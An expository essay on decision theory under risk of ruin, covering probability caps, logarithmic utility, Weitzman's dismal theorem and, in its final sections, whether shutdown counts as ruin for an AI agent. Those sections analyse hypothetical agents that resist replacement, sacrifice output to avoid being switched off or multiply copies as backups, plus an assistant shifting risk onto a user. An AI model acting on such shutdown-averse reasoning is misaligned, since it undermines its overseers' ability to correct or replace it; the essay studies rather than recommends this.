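Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to ruin that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They answer the objection that nobody following it could cross a road by pointing out that pedestrians look before they cross and that one person's death does not spread to others. They also count some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for over three billion years. Without some such step, their advice to avoid every action that could lead to ruin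 might rule out every action. But a record of survival can only put an upper limit on a risk. After n independent trials without a disaster, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. Ignoring the remaining risk is sensible for an agent that considers ruin finitely bad, but not an option for one that gives ruin infinite disvalue.

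The ruin-first rule also fails when the future is endless. If every policy leaves a risk of at least h > 0 in each period, the probability of surviving n periods is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy then has a ruin probability of 1, even if the agent can expect to last two years under one and ten thousand under another. The tie-breaker can't separate them, because it averages over the cases in which the agent survives, and those have probability zero, so the agent is again indifferent between all its options.

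The agent could instead compare its chances of surviving for some finite period, but its choice may then depend on the length of that period. Suppose one policy carries a 1% risk every year, and another carries a 5% risk at the start and 0.1% a year after that. The first policy is safer over three years, with a total risk of about 3% against just over 5%, but much more dangerous over twenty years, at about 18% against 7%.

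### A cap on the probability of ruin

An agent can set a limit on its probability of ruin and maximise utility within that limit, rather than make ruin as unlikely as possible. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (Bayraktar and Young, 2012) solves this problem for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one and decides how fast to spend. The investor dies at a random time, with the same hazard at every age. The investor maximises expected utility from spending before death or bankruptcy, whichever comes first, while keeping the probability of going bankrupt before death under the limit. Because death ends the exposure to bankruptcy, this probability does not have to approach 1.

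A cap on the probability of ruin works like a finite penalty for ruin. Suppose a strategy is the best one available when bankruptcy carries a certain penalty, and its probability of ruin exactly equals the cap. Any other strategy within the cap has the same or a lower probability of ruin, so its expected penalty is no larger. If it also gave more utility from spending, it would be better under the penalty, which contradicts the assumption that the first strategy was best. Bayraktar and Young prove that a suitable penalty exists for every level of starting wealth. A computer can find it by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible penalties, because a harsher penalty makes ruin less likely.

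Their results imply that an investor with logarithmic utility of spending accepts some chance of bankruptcy under any finite penalty, and that this chance tends to zero only as the penalty grows without limit. So an investor who sets a positive cap on that chance behaves as if ruin were finitely bad. The implied penalty depends on the cap and the investor's wealth, and need not match any considered view of how bad ruin would be.

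A cap can also be as rigid as the ruin-first rule. An agent with a cap of 1% has to take the two-dollar gamble, but raising the cap to 1.01% lets it take the billion-dollar one. Within the cap, an agent that maximises expected logarithm given survival gives ruin no weight, and would let its probability rise from zero to 1% for an extra cent. If every option exceeds the cap, no option is allowed. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, assign an infinite cost to a problem that no policy can solve within its limit, so under their convention a cap that is too strict brings back the original difficulty.

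### Plans that the agent will not carry out

Caps on the probability of ruin also make it hard to stick to a plan. Chow and Pavone illustrate this with an example adapted from Haviv, in which someone with a lottery ticket wants to keep the probability of bankruptcy at or below 30%.

| Result of the lottery | Choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (10%) | Squander | 50 | 100% |
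| Win (10%) | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Loss (90%) | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Loss (90%) | Save | 10 | 20% |

Before the draw, the best plan within the 30% cap is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The total chance of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28%, and the expected satisfaction is 14. But if the ticket wins, squandering would mean certain bankruptcy, so someone who applies the same cap again has to save. They would also save after a loss, and saving in both cases gives an expected satisfaction of only 12.

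Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, trace such reversals to missing information. In an ordinary planning problem, the best action depends only on the present situation. When there is a limit on the probability of some final outcome, the best action also depends on what would have happened if events had gone differently. Here, the winner's plan to squander stays under the cap only because a loser would have saved. Carpentier and colleagues show that consistency returns if decisions depend on both the actual situation and the full probability distribution over situations, but say the resulting equations are intractable in practice.

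Chow and Pavone restore consistency by replacing the fixed cap with a risk allowance that changes as events unfold. In the lottery example, an allowance of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss averages 28%, so the original plan can go ahead. But someone who wanted to keep the risk of bankruptcy below 30% must then accept certain bankruptcy if they win.

The original plan, which the cap selects, is inconsistent, and it is also odd because no fixed penalty for bankruptcy would lead to it. After a loss, squandering adds 10 units of satisfaction and 20 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is below 50 units. After a win, it adds 20 units and 95 points, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 21. Any fixed penalty low enough to justify squandering after a win would therefore justify it after a loss too. The equivalence that Bayraktar and Young prove requires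 the probability of ruin to change continuously with the penalty, but here it can only jump, because there are just four plans to choose from.

### Information that the agent would rather not have

A cap on the chance of ruin can make free information harmful. Suppose the cap is 1% and an attractive venture carries a 0.9% chance of ruin, so the agent may go ahead. A free test would reveal that the true chance is either 0.1% or 1.7%, with equal probability. The agent would have to give up the venture after the worse result, so taking the test halves its chance of going ahead. It gets no credit for the lower risk of ruin, because the risk was already under the cap, and it would therefore prefer to skip the test.

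*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains the classical position that free information never has negative value for an agent that can ignore it. It also finds that information can harm agents who have to act on it if they judge options by the worst case among several probability distributions. The capped agent is in a similar position, because the cap applies to its updated probability even if it would rather forget the test.

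Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a problem with this kind of constraint where information has negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* is a sceptical response that criticises Blau for only hinting at the wider connections he draws between constrained problems and Bayesian theory. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, later used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within this framework.

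An agent that follows the ruin-first rule over a finite horizon avoids both problems. Its total probability of ruin is the weighted average of the probabilities after each possible event, so a plan that minimizes the total also minimizes the probability after every event that might occur. A fixed finite penalty for ruin is consistent for the same reason. It also lets the agent accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of ruin for a billion dollars, but only because ruin no longer has infinite disvalue.

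## How much the agent gives up for protection

A logarithmic agent will pay any price short of everything it owns to remove its only chance of ruin, but surprisingly little to remove a chance of near-ruin. Suppose it has wealth W and faces a probability p of falling to a residual r. If it pays a fee x to remove the risk, it has W − x for certain. The highest fee it will accept makes this amount equal to the geometric expectation of keeping the risk, which is W^(1−p) × r^p. So

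x = W(1 − (r/W)^p)

With W = 100, p = one in a million and r = 10⁻⁹, the fee for protection against losing practically everything is about 0.0025. That is 25 times the expected loss, but only a quarter of a cent if the wealth is in dollars.

| Residual r | Highest fee, risk of one in a million | Highest fee, risk of 1% | Highest fee, risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 4.5 | 37 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 | 22 | 92 |
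| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.07 | 99.9 | all but 6 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0 | anything below 100 | anything below 100 | anything below 100 |

When p is small, the fee is roughly pW ln(W/r), so each tenfold cut in the residual r adds only about 2.3pW to the fee. For the agent to pay half its wealth to remove a one-in-a-million risk, r/W must be about 10 to the power −301,030. Even a fee of 1% requires a ratio of about 10 to the power −4,365. By comparison, one atom is roughly 10⁻⁸⁰ of all the atoms in the observable universe. An agent that owned all those atoms and faced a one-in-a-million risk of being left with one would pay less than 0.02% of them to remove the risk.

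The agent therefore makes extreme payments against tiny risks only if the residual is exactly zero or too small to correspond to anything real. When the residual is zero, the formula gives x = W, but the agent won't pay that much because it would then have nothing. It will pay any smaller fee, so there is no highest fee it will accept.

Logarithmic utility leads to these modest payments, but other utility functions that fall without limit at zero can lead to much larger ones. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, an agent with 100 would pay 99.999 to remove the one-in-a-million chance of falling to 10⁻⁹.

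### Choosing how much to spend

Most protection reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose the agent has 100 and spending s lowers the probability of disaster to P = 0.01e^(−0.1s). The risk is 1% with no spending, and every 10 units spent cut whatever risk remains by about 63%. If a disaster leaves a fixed residual r, the agent chooses s to maximise

(1 − P) ln(100 − s) + P ln r

Spending a little more reduces expected utility at a rate of (1 − P)/(100 − s) because it leaves the agent with less wealth. It also lowers the probability of ruin, P, at a rate of 0.1P, which raises expected utility at a rate of 0.1P[ln(100 − s) − ln r]. The agent spends until the loss rate equals the gain rate. If the residual r is 1, the loss rate at zero spending is 0.0099 and the gain rate is 0.0046, so the agent spends nothing. It spends only if r is below about 0.005.

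| Residual r | Best spending out of 100 | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 8 | 0.43% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | about 38 | 0.023% |
| 10 to the power −1,287 | about 50 | 0.007% |
| 10 to the power −8.7 million | about 99 | 0.00005% |

If disaster leaves exactly nothing, expected utility is minus infinity at every level of spending. The ruin-first rule still ranks the levels, but none is best. Below 100, each increase in spending lowers the chance of ruin, so 99 is better than 98, and 99.9 is better still. But spending all 100 leaves the agent with nothing, which is itself ruin.

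If the smallest coin is a cent, the rule does have an optimum, which is to spend $99.99 and live on the last cent. Raising spending from $99 to $99.99 uses up 99% of the money the agent has left and lowers its chance of ruin by about one in 21 million.

### The dismal theorem

Economists came across a related problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, sets present consumption at 1 and lets consumption about two centuries from now be an uncertain amount C. He then works out how much present consumption people would give up, at the margin, for an extra unit of future consumption that arrives whatever happens. The answer depends on marginal utility, the extra utility from a small increase in consumption. For logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/C, so the price of a sure future unit is

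β × E(1/C)

Here E stands for the probability-weighted average and β is the weight on future utility relative to present utility.

The average of 1/C depends heavily on the worst outcomes. If ln C has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average is e^(s²/2). This is about 1.6 when s is 1, about 270,000 when s is 5, and about 5 × 10²¹ when s is 10. A finite number of observations can't rule out large values of s. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the probability of a large s falls only as a power of s, while e^(s²/2) grows faster than any power. Averaging over the possible values of s therefore gives an infinite price, however many observations there are.

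Once people allow for their uncertainty about s, ln C has a Student-t distribution, which looks like the normal distribution in the middle but gives much more probability to extreme values. The size of this difference depends on the degrees of freedom, a number that rises as data accumulate.

Weitzman's result covers every utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive minimum. The logarithm is unusual among these functions because its expected utility can still be finite. Expected logarithmic utility is the average of ln C, which exists whenever the Student-t distribution has more than one degree of freedom. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reports a finding by the economist John Geweke that expected utility is unbounded for every coefficient of relative risk aversion except 1, the logarithmic case. Consumption in this model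 can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so a logarithmic agent needs no convention for ln 0.

Suppose ln C has a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred on zero and with a scale of 1. Consumption then has about one chance in 860 of falling below a billionth of today's. But the average of ln C is zero, so a logarithmic agent finds this future exactly as good as a certain consumption of 1 and would pay nothing to swap one for the other. This example is an exception to Weitzman's claim that other measures, such as willingness to pay to avoid uncertainty, give results similar to his price.

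If the same agent does not discount the future, it would give up 2.4% of its present consumption for a guaranteed extra billionth of a unit in the future. For a guaranteed 10⁻³⁰⁰ of a unit, it would give up 0.07%. As the guaranteed amount shrinks, the consumption given up per guaranteed unit rises without limit, while the total given up falls towards zero. "Infinite willingness to pay" refers to the amount per unit and does not mean that the agent would give up everything it has.

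### From the first sliver to the whole sacrifice

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, raised this objection in 2009. They argued that if the first sliver of sure future consumption has infinite value, people should transfer more than a sliver, after which the value of a further sliver is finite. Millner (2013) generalises the argument in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Under mild conditions, there is exactly one best transfer, and it is always less than all of present consumption.

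Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility gives equal weight to the present and the future. Its consumption is 1 now and will later be 1 with probability 1 − q and zero otherwise. If it can move a fraction a of its present consumption to the future with certainty, the best a solves 2a² + qa − q = 0. The agent moves 6.8% of its consumption for a 1% chance of zero, and 0.07% for a one-in-a-million chance. The transfer is small because even a small one removes the chance of ruin by raising the worst future outcome from zero to a.

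Millner doubts that anyone can make such a transfer. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies, and a sacrifice today may only make it less likely. He models this by letting consumption fall as T^(−d) when warming T is very high, while the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g). Spending on cutting emissions can raise g. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of γ, expected utility is finite only if

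g > 1 + d(γ − 1)

If d is 2, as in a widely used economic model, and g is 2, as in a simple theory of climate feedbacks, expected utility converges only if the coefficient is below 1.5. With steeper damages of d = 6.7, the coefficient must be below 1.15. If the coefficient is higher and no policy can raise g enough, expected utility diverges under every policy and the theorem applies to the whole sacrifice.

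For logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the condition becomes g > 1. Every such distribution satisfies this, since otherwise its probabilities could not add up to one. So a logarithmic agent's expected utility stays finite in this model, however steep the damages.

That changes if consumption can reach zero. Millner thinks it must at some temperature, and points out that standard damage formulas leave some consumption even when the average temperature is high enough to boil blood. If no policy can rule out zero consumption, the logarithmic agent again faces some chance of ruin whichever option it chooses.

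Nordhaus observes that Weitzman's analysis contains no policies. He argues that if nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they may not affect which policy is best, even though they dominate the expected loss. This is right when the loss common to all policies is finite and cancels out of the comparison, but not when that loss is infinite.

In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick objects to the idea of insuring against total destruction. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone, nobody would buy a policy that paid the next generation afterwards, so its price would be zero rather than infinite. This is a good objection to treating a unit of consumption as certain when no one may be alive to receive it, but it doesn't apply to paying to deflect the asteroid.

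### The asteroid and the value of a life

Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption has infinite disvalue, society should spend the money even if the chance of a strike is 10 to the power −1,000,000. Society would stop only at "going extinct to prevent extinction". He finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

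For a logarithmic agent, his example depends on the asteroid strike leaving exactly nothing. To give up a tenth of its wealth to remove a risk of 10⁻¹⁰, the agent would have to expect the strike to leave only about 10 to the power −458 million of that wealth. If it expected to keep any amount that could be described in physical terms, it would accept the risk instead.

Weitzman had already accepted that the infinity must be removed, and he does so with a consumption floor D that stands for death or the end of civilisation. He sets D using a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. Someone who faces a small extra risk q of death needs about λq of extra consumption to make up for it. For an individual, Weitzman takes λ to be about 100 times consumption per person. With a risk aversion coefficient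 of 2, this puts D at about 1% of present consumption.

The same calculation for logarithmic utility gives D = e^(−λ), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when λ is 100. Putting this into the payment formula as the residual shows that the agent would give up a fraction

1 − e^(−λp)

of its consumption to remove a probability p of catastrophe. At λ = 100, it gives up 0.01% to remove a one-in-a-million risk, so an ordinary valuation of life produces ordinary caution about tiny risks.

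The right λ for a whole civilisation is much less clear. Weitzman considers a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Society would then give up 83% of consumption if its coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, and 99.3% if its utility is logarithmic. With logarithmic utility and a λ of 100, it would give up 39%.

This underlies his reply to proposals to bound the utility function or cut off the distribution. Doing either is easy, he writes, but it replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number that depends on a bound nobody understands. In the Student-t example above, a logarithmic agent's price for a sure future unit is about 10³⁹ when λ is 100 and about 10⁴²⁸ when λ is 1,000.

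The reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. If the agent can transfer an amount a with certainty, marginal utility after the transfer is at most 1/a, so moving a floor that is already far below a hardly changes the best transfer. If the agent can only pay to make catastrophe less likely, λ largely determines how much it should pay, and Weitzman is right that the floor has only moved the difficulty.

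Millner considers the utility function the weakest part of the theorem. He proposes a smooth alternative whose relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. With this function, both expected utility and the price of a sure unit are finite. In his example, raising one of the function's parameters from 0.001 to 1 changes the price by a factor of about 100 million, much as Weitzman warned, but the price hardly changes as the parameter rises above 1.

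Nordhaus has also used society's small spending on asteroid defence as evidence that people would not pay much to avoid extinction. Millner replies that a society may be far more averse to catastrophe than the individuals whose behaviour economists observe. He constructs a population in which everyone assigns a finite utility to zero consumption, but that utility varies from person to person with no lower limit. When he adds up their utilities, total welfare can be minus infinity even at a positive level of consumption. The most fearful people drive this result, and they can be so small a share of the population that a sample of ordinary people would probably miss them.

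### How likely is near-zero consumption?

Other critics doubt that extreme losses are as probable as the theorem requires. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of his observations. He fitted a power law to the largest falls and got exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the data and the cut-off. With an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if the risk aversion coefficient were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. With logarithmic utility, expected marginal utility is finite for any positive exponent.

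Nordhaus fits his power law to consumption itself, while Weitzman's applies to the logarithm of consumption and so makes extreme losses far more likely. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is at least a thousand times less likely than the one before. In the Student-t example, consumption below 10⁻¹⁰ is only about a fifth less likely than consumption below 10⁻⁹.

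The thinner tail fits the historical record better over the range it covers, but the record contains no collapse of the whole world economy. Weitzman argues that such records are always too short to settle the probabilities of events outside their range. A later paper, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), fits two distributions to the same estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the normal one.

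Nordhaus also uses ice-core data to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman also anticipated this kind of argument in his 2009 paper. Even if physics limits the temperature, he says, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the loss of welfare remains practically unbounded. In his later paper, he points out that a standard damage formula puts the cost of 10°C of warming at only 19% of output, which over two centuries is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2%. A formula with damages this small makes catastrophe look negligible at almost any probability.

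McKitrick traces the infinity to the use of ln C for growth in consumption. He treats ln C as an approximation to the percentage change that is poor for large losses, so he uses the exact percentage instead. He then assumes that every change between a worst loss and a 50% gain is equally likely. With a coefficient of 2, the agent gives up 0.9% of present consumption for a sure future unit if the worst loss is 25%, and 13.3% if it is 95%. With logarithmic utility, the agent would give up only 2.3% when the worst loss is 95%, and about 14% if the worst case left a billionth of present consumption.

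Weitzman's model defines growth as ln C and gives it a fat-tailed distribution, so ln C is not an approximation there. McKitrick's prices are finite because he assumes that at least 5% of consumption survives. His calculation therefore shows how much the theorem depends on extreme losses, but not that such losses are impossible.

Millner questions how Weitzman represents ignorance about s. Choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, another standard method, makes large values of s exponentially unlikely. Millner says that this gives a thin tail, and McKitrick repeats the point as a way to avoid the theorem. But if ln C is normal for any given s, the average of 1/C is still infinite, because e^(s²/2) also outgrows an exponential. The average is finite only if the probability of a large s falls about as fast as a normal distribution does.

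### Protection over long horizons

Extremely unlikely events can also dominate a decision when the probabilities are known and no distribution has a fat tail. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies an investor whose wealth grows or shrinks by some percentage in each of many periods. Over a long horizon, the share of bad periods will almost certainly be close to its expected value. The probability of any given share far from that value falls exponentially with the number of periods, but the utility at stake can grow exponentially too. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, utility is −1/w at wealth w, so disutility doubles each time wealth halves. A rare run of bad luck dominates the investor's decision if the utility at stake grows faster than the probability falls.

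Logarithmic utility is the exception. The logarithm of wealth after many periods is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, so if no single period can wipe the investor out, utility grows or falls only in proportion to the number of periods. The probability of an unlikely history falls exponentially, so the influence of such histories disappears, even though the logarithm is unbounded at both ends. Eden and colleagues note that the logarithmic investor plans for the typical share of good and bad periods, as Kelly's gambler does.

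In one of their examples, a stock returns 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the rest, while cash loses 3% every period. The investor chooses what share of wealth to keep in the stock and restores that share each period.

| Utility of final wealth w | Share in the stock |
|---|---|
| w (risk-neutral) | 100% |
| w − 1/w | 87% |
| ln w | 82% |
| −1/w (coefficient 2) | 51% |

The investor with a coefficient of 2 acts as if 8.6% of periods were bad instead of 5%. The probability of such a high share tends to zero as the horizon grows, but the investor plans for it anyway. The investor with utility w − 1/w is close to risk-neutral when rich and very afraid of ruin when poor. Holding only the stock would almost certainly make this investor rich in the long run, but the investor keeps 13% of the portfolio in cash for fear of the rare exceptions. This caution lowers the investor's certainty-equivalent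 growth rate (the guaranteed rate that is as good as the gamble) from about 5.4% to 4.3% per period.

The investor can avoid this cost by splitting the initial wealth between two funds and never moving money between them. One fund holds only the stock, and the other keeps 51% in it. The first provides the growth, while the second limits the damage in the rare histories where the first collapses. Over a long enough horizon, even a small fixed share in the safer fund brings the certainty-equivalent growth rate arbitrarily close to 5.4%. Knowing in advance how many bad periods lie ahead would not raise this limit.

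Eden and colleagues don't claim that planning around such improbable histories is wise. They leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over very long horizons, and suggest that the theory may be stretched "beyond plausibility" there.

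## Whether being switched off counts as having nothing

How much a logarithmic agent will give up for protection depends on what a disaster would leave it. What bankruptcy leaves an investor can be measured as a bank balance. Being switched off is an event with no such amount attached, so it counts as ruin only if whoever defined the utility function decided that it puts zero inside the logarithm. Ruin and elimination can easily happen without each other, since an investor can lose everything and live on, and an owner can switch off a program that has a million dollars in its account.

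### Resources the agent holds

Suppose a trading program's utility is the logarithm of the dollars it holds, and its owner switches it off on Friday with a million dollars in the account. If "holds" means the account balance, its utility is still 13.8. If "holds" means money the program can spend, it holds nothing and its utility is minus infinity. If the owner restarts it on Monday, its utility under the second definition is minus infinity on Saturday and 13.8 on Monday, so the result also depends on when utility is measured.

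*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes terminal states in a way that fits the second reading. Someone outside may restore parts of the system, but from the agent's own perspective its capacity to act falls to zero. Elimination is therefore ruin if the logarithm measures capacity to act, but this description doesn't justify choosing that measure.

Even an agent that stops when its resources run out need not treat that as infinitely bad. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) models agents that maximise the expected sum of their rewards but have to stop when their budget reaches zero. In one example, an AI assistant has one reply left to give a user whose satisfaction is 10. The user will end the conversation if satisfaction reaches zero, and the assistant counts any loss greater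 than 10 as a loss of 10.

| Reply | Change in satisfaction | Average change | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer because most of the possible loss falls on the user. If its utility were the logarithm of the final satisfaction level, both answers would carry a chance of ruin, so it would ask for more detail instead. With more rounds to come, the assistant without logarithmic utility would also have future rewards to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this pushes agents towards safer actions, so a finite loss at zero can make an agent either reckless or cautious.

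### Results that outlast the agent

Suppose an agent values the logarithm of the number of items it has produced, and it will make 10,000 if nobody interrupts it. If its operator switches it off after 1,000 items, its utility is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, compared with 9.2 for all 10,000. If the operator switches it off before the first item, the total is zero and its utility is negative infinity, so the shutdown is ruin.

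The difference shows in what the agent would give up to remove a 1% chance of immediate shutdown.

| Items already made | Guaranteed total as good as taking the risk |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9,989 |
| 1,000 | 9,772 |
| 1 | 9,120 |
| 0 | none: even a guaranteed total of 1 is better |

The agent would give up about 228 items for protection if it had already made 1,000, but 9,999 if it had made none. With none made, it would also rush to make its first item. Suppose it can use its materials either to make two crude items immediately, with no risk, or to spend an hour building a machine that will make 10,000. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown during that hour, it makes the crude items, whereas an agent that had already made one item would build the machine.

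How the agent counts the finished items determines whether they protect it from ruin. If it counts items ever produced, the total can never return to zero. If it counts items that still exist next year, a warehouse fire could destroy them all, so even an agent with 1,000 items faces some chance of ruin. If it counts every such item in the world, the ones other people made keep the total above zero, much as a constant added inside the logarithm would.

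### Copies and successors

An agent's work can also continue after its elimination. *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025), a speculative paper on quantum mechanics, treats copies that share a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as the same agent. On that view, switching off one copy doesn't eliminate the agent while another is running. But whether the shutdown is ruin still depends on what the copies value. If each values only what it holds itself, a second copy's wealth doesn't help one that has nothing. If they value results in the world, the work needs to continue, but a successor with a completely different policy can continue it just as well.

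Suppose the agent has made no items, and its operator plans to replace it with a successor that is certain to make 9,000. If the agent's utility includes the successor's output, being replaced instead of staying to make 10,000 lowers its utility by only ln(10,000/9,000), or about 0.1. If the successor is certain to make 12,000, the agent prefers to be replaced. If the successor might make nothing, the agent refuses to be replaced as long as it is sure to make at least one item by staying. If the agent's utility covers only items it makes itself, replacement is ruin however productive the successor is.

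Copies can serve as backups. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of stopping before it makes anything, the chance that ten copies all make nothing is only 10⁻²⁰. An agent following the ruin-first rule would still give up almost all its expected output to add an eleventh copy, even if a power cut could stop every copy at once.

### A separate utility for extinction

Elimination can also have a utility of its own, without going through the logarithm at all. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes this approach to human extinction. In his model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. For simplicity, all the growth and risk happen at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Extinction has a utility of zero, and a year of life at consumption c has a utility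 of

u(c) = ū + ln c

where today's consumption is 1. The constant ū is the utility of a year of life at today's consumption. Without it, life today would have a utility of ln 1, or zero, and would be no better than extinction. Jones sets it from estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. These put a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times annual consumption per person. With logarithmic utility, this multiple equals ū + ln c, so ū is 6.

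Society's expected utility is then proportional to

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

An extra year of AI raises survivors' utility by 0.1, but it also carries a 1% chance of losing all their utility, an expected loss of 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) after T years. The gain and the expected loss are equal when 6 + 0.1T = 10, so the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss exceeds the gain even in the first year (0.12 against 0.10), and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

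The gamble is less attractive than its 55-fold gain makes it seem. It raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7, so society would be just as happy with a risk-free doubling of consumption.

If extinction instead counted as zero consumption in the logarithm, any use of the AI would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and society would refuse it however small the yearly risk. Both cases use the same curve for positive consumption, but their conclusions differ because Jones puts extinction 6 units below life today rather than infinitely far below it. Changing ū while keeping the yearly risk at 1% shows how much the conclusion depends on this number.

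| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption (ū) | Best number of years | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 2,981-fold | 55% |
| 6 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.7-fold | 10% |
| 10 or more | 0 | none | 0% |

A value of 10 is therefore enough to make society refuse the AI completely at this level of risk.

Jones's utility function still falls without limit as the consumption of living people approaches zero. A year of life has zero utility when consumption is e⁻⁶ of today's level, or about $100 a year. Below that, survival is worse than extinction in the model. If ln 0 counts as minus infinity, surviving forever on nothing is infinitely bad, so a society would choose certain extinction over a one-in-a-trillion chance of that outcome, even if it were otherwise certain to prosper.

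Society accepts the large gamble partly because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 and a year of life today keeps the same value, society would use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately. With logarithmic utility, society would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty to get it, a result he finds "unappealing".

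Logarithmic utility does not make society reluctant to spend on protection, however. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. His baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, and spending can remove up to half of it. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. Changing the coefficient in his formula to 1, which gives logarithmic utility, raises this to about 18% if the value of life stays the same.

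### Death as a reward of zero

A designer who never specifies the utility of elimination may still set it by accident. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities of its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

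If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and death counts as zero, death is the worst possible outcome. An agent that knows its environment will avoid any action certain to kill it, as long as another action offers a positive expected reward. Subtracting a large enough constant makes every reward negative, but death stays at zero and becomes the best outcome. The agent then takes a deadly action whenever one is available.

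A small example shows the switch when death is a risk rather than a certainty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The table shows what happens when the designer adds the same constant to both rewards.

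| Constant added | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | safe |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | risky |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | risky |

The preferred action changes at −0.5, when both rewards are still positive. Adding a constant to an agent's total utility never affects its choices, but adding a constant to the reward at each step changes the total more for a long life than for a short one. If the designer represents death explicitly and adds the same constant to death's reward, the safe action stays ahead by a third of a unit in every row.

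Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Its estimated chance of death from the actions it takes tends to zero, but never reaches zero because AIXI always gives some weight to hypotheses on which it dies. If death had infinite disvalue, AIXI would be indifferent between all its options. It can prefer some options to others because its rewards are bounded and death counts as zero reward.

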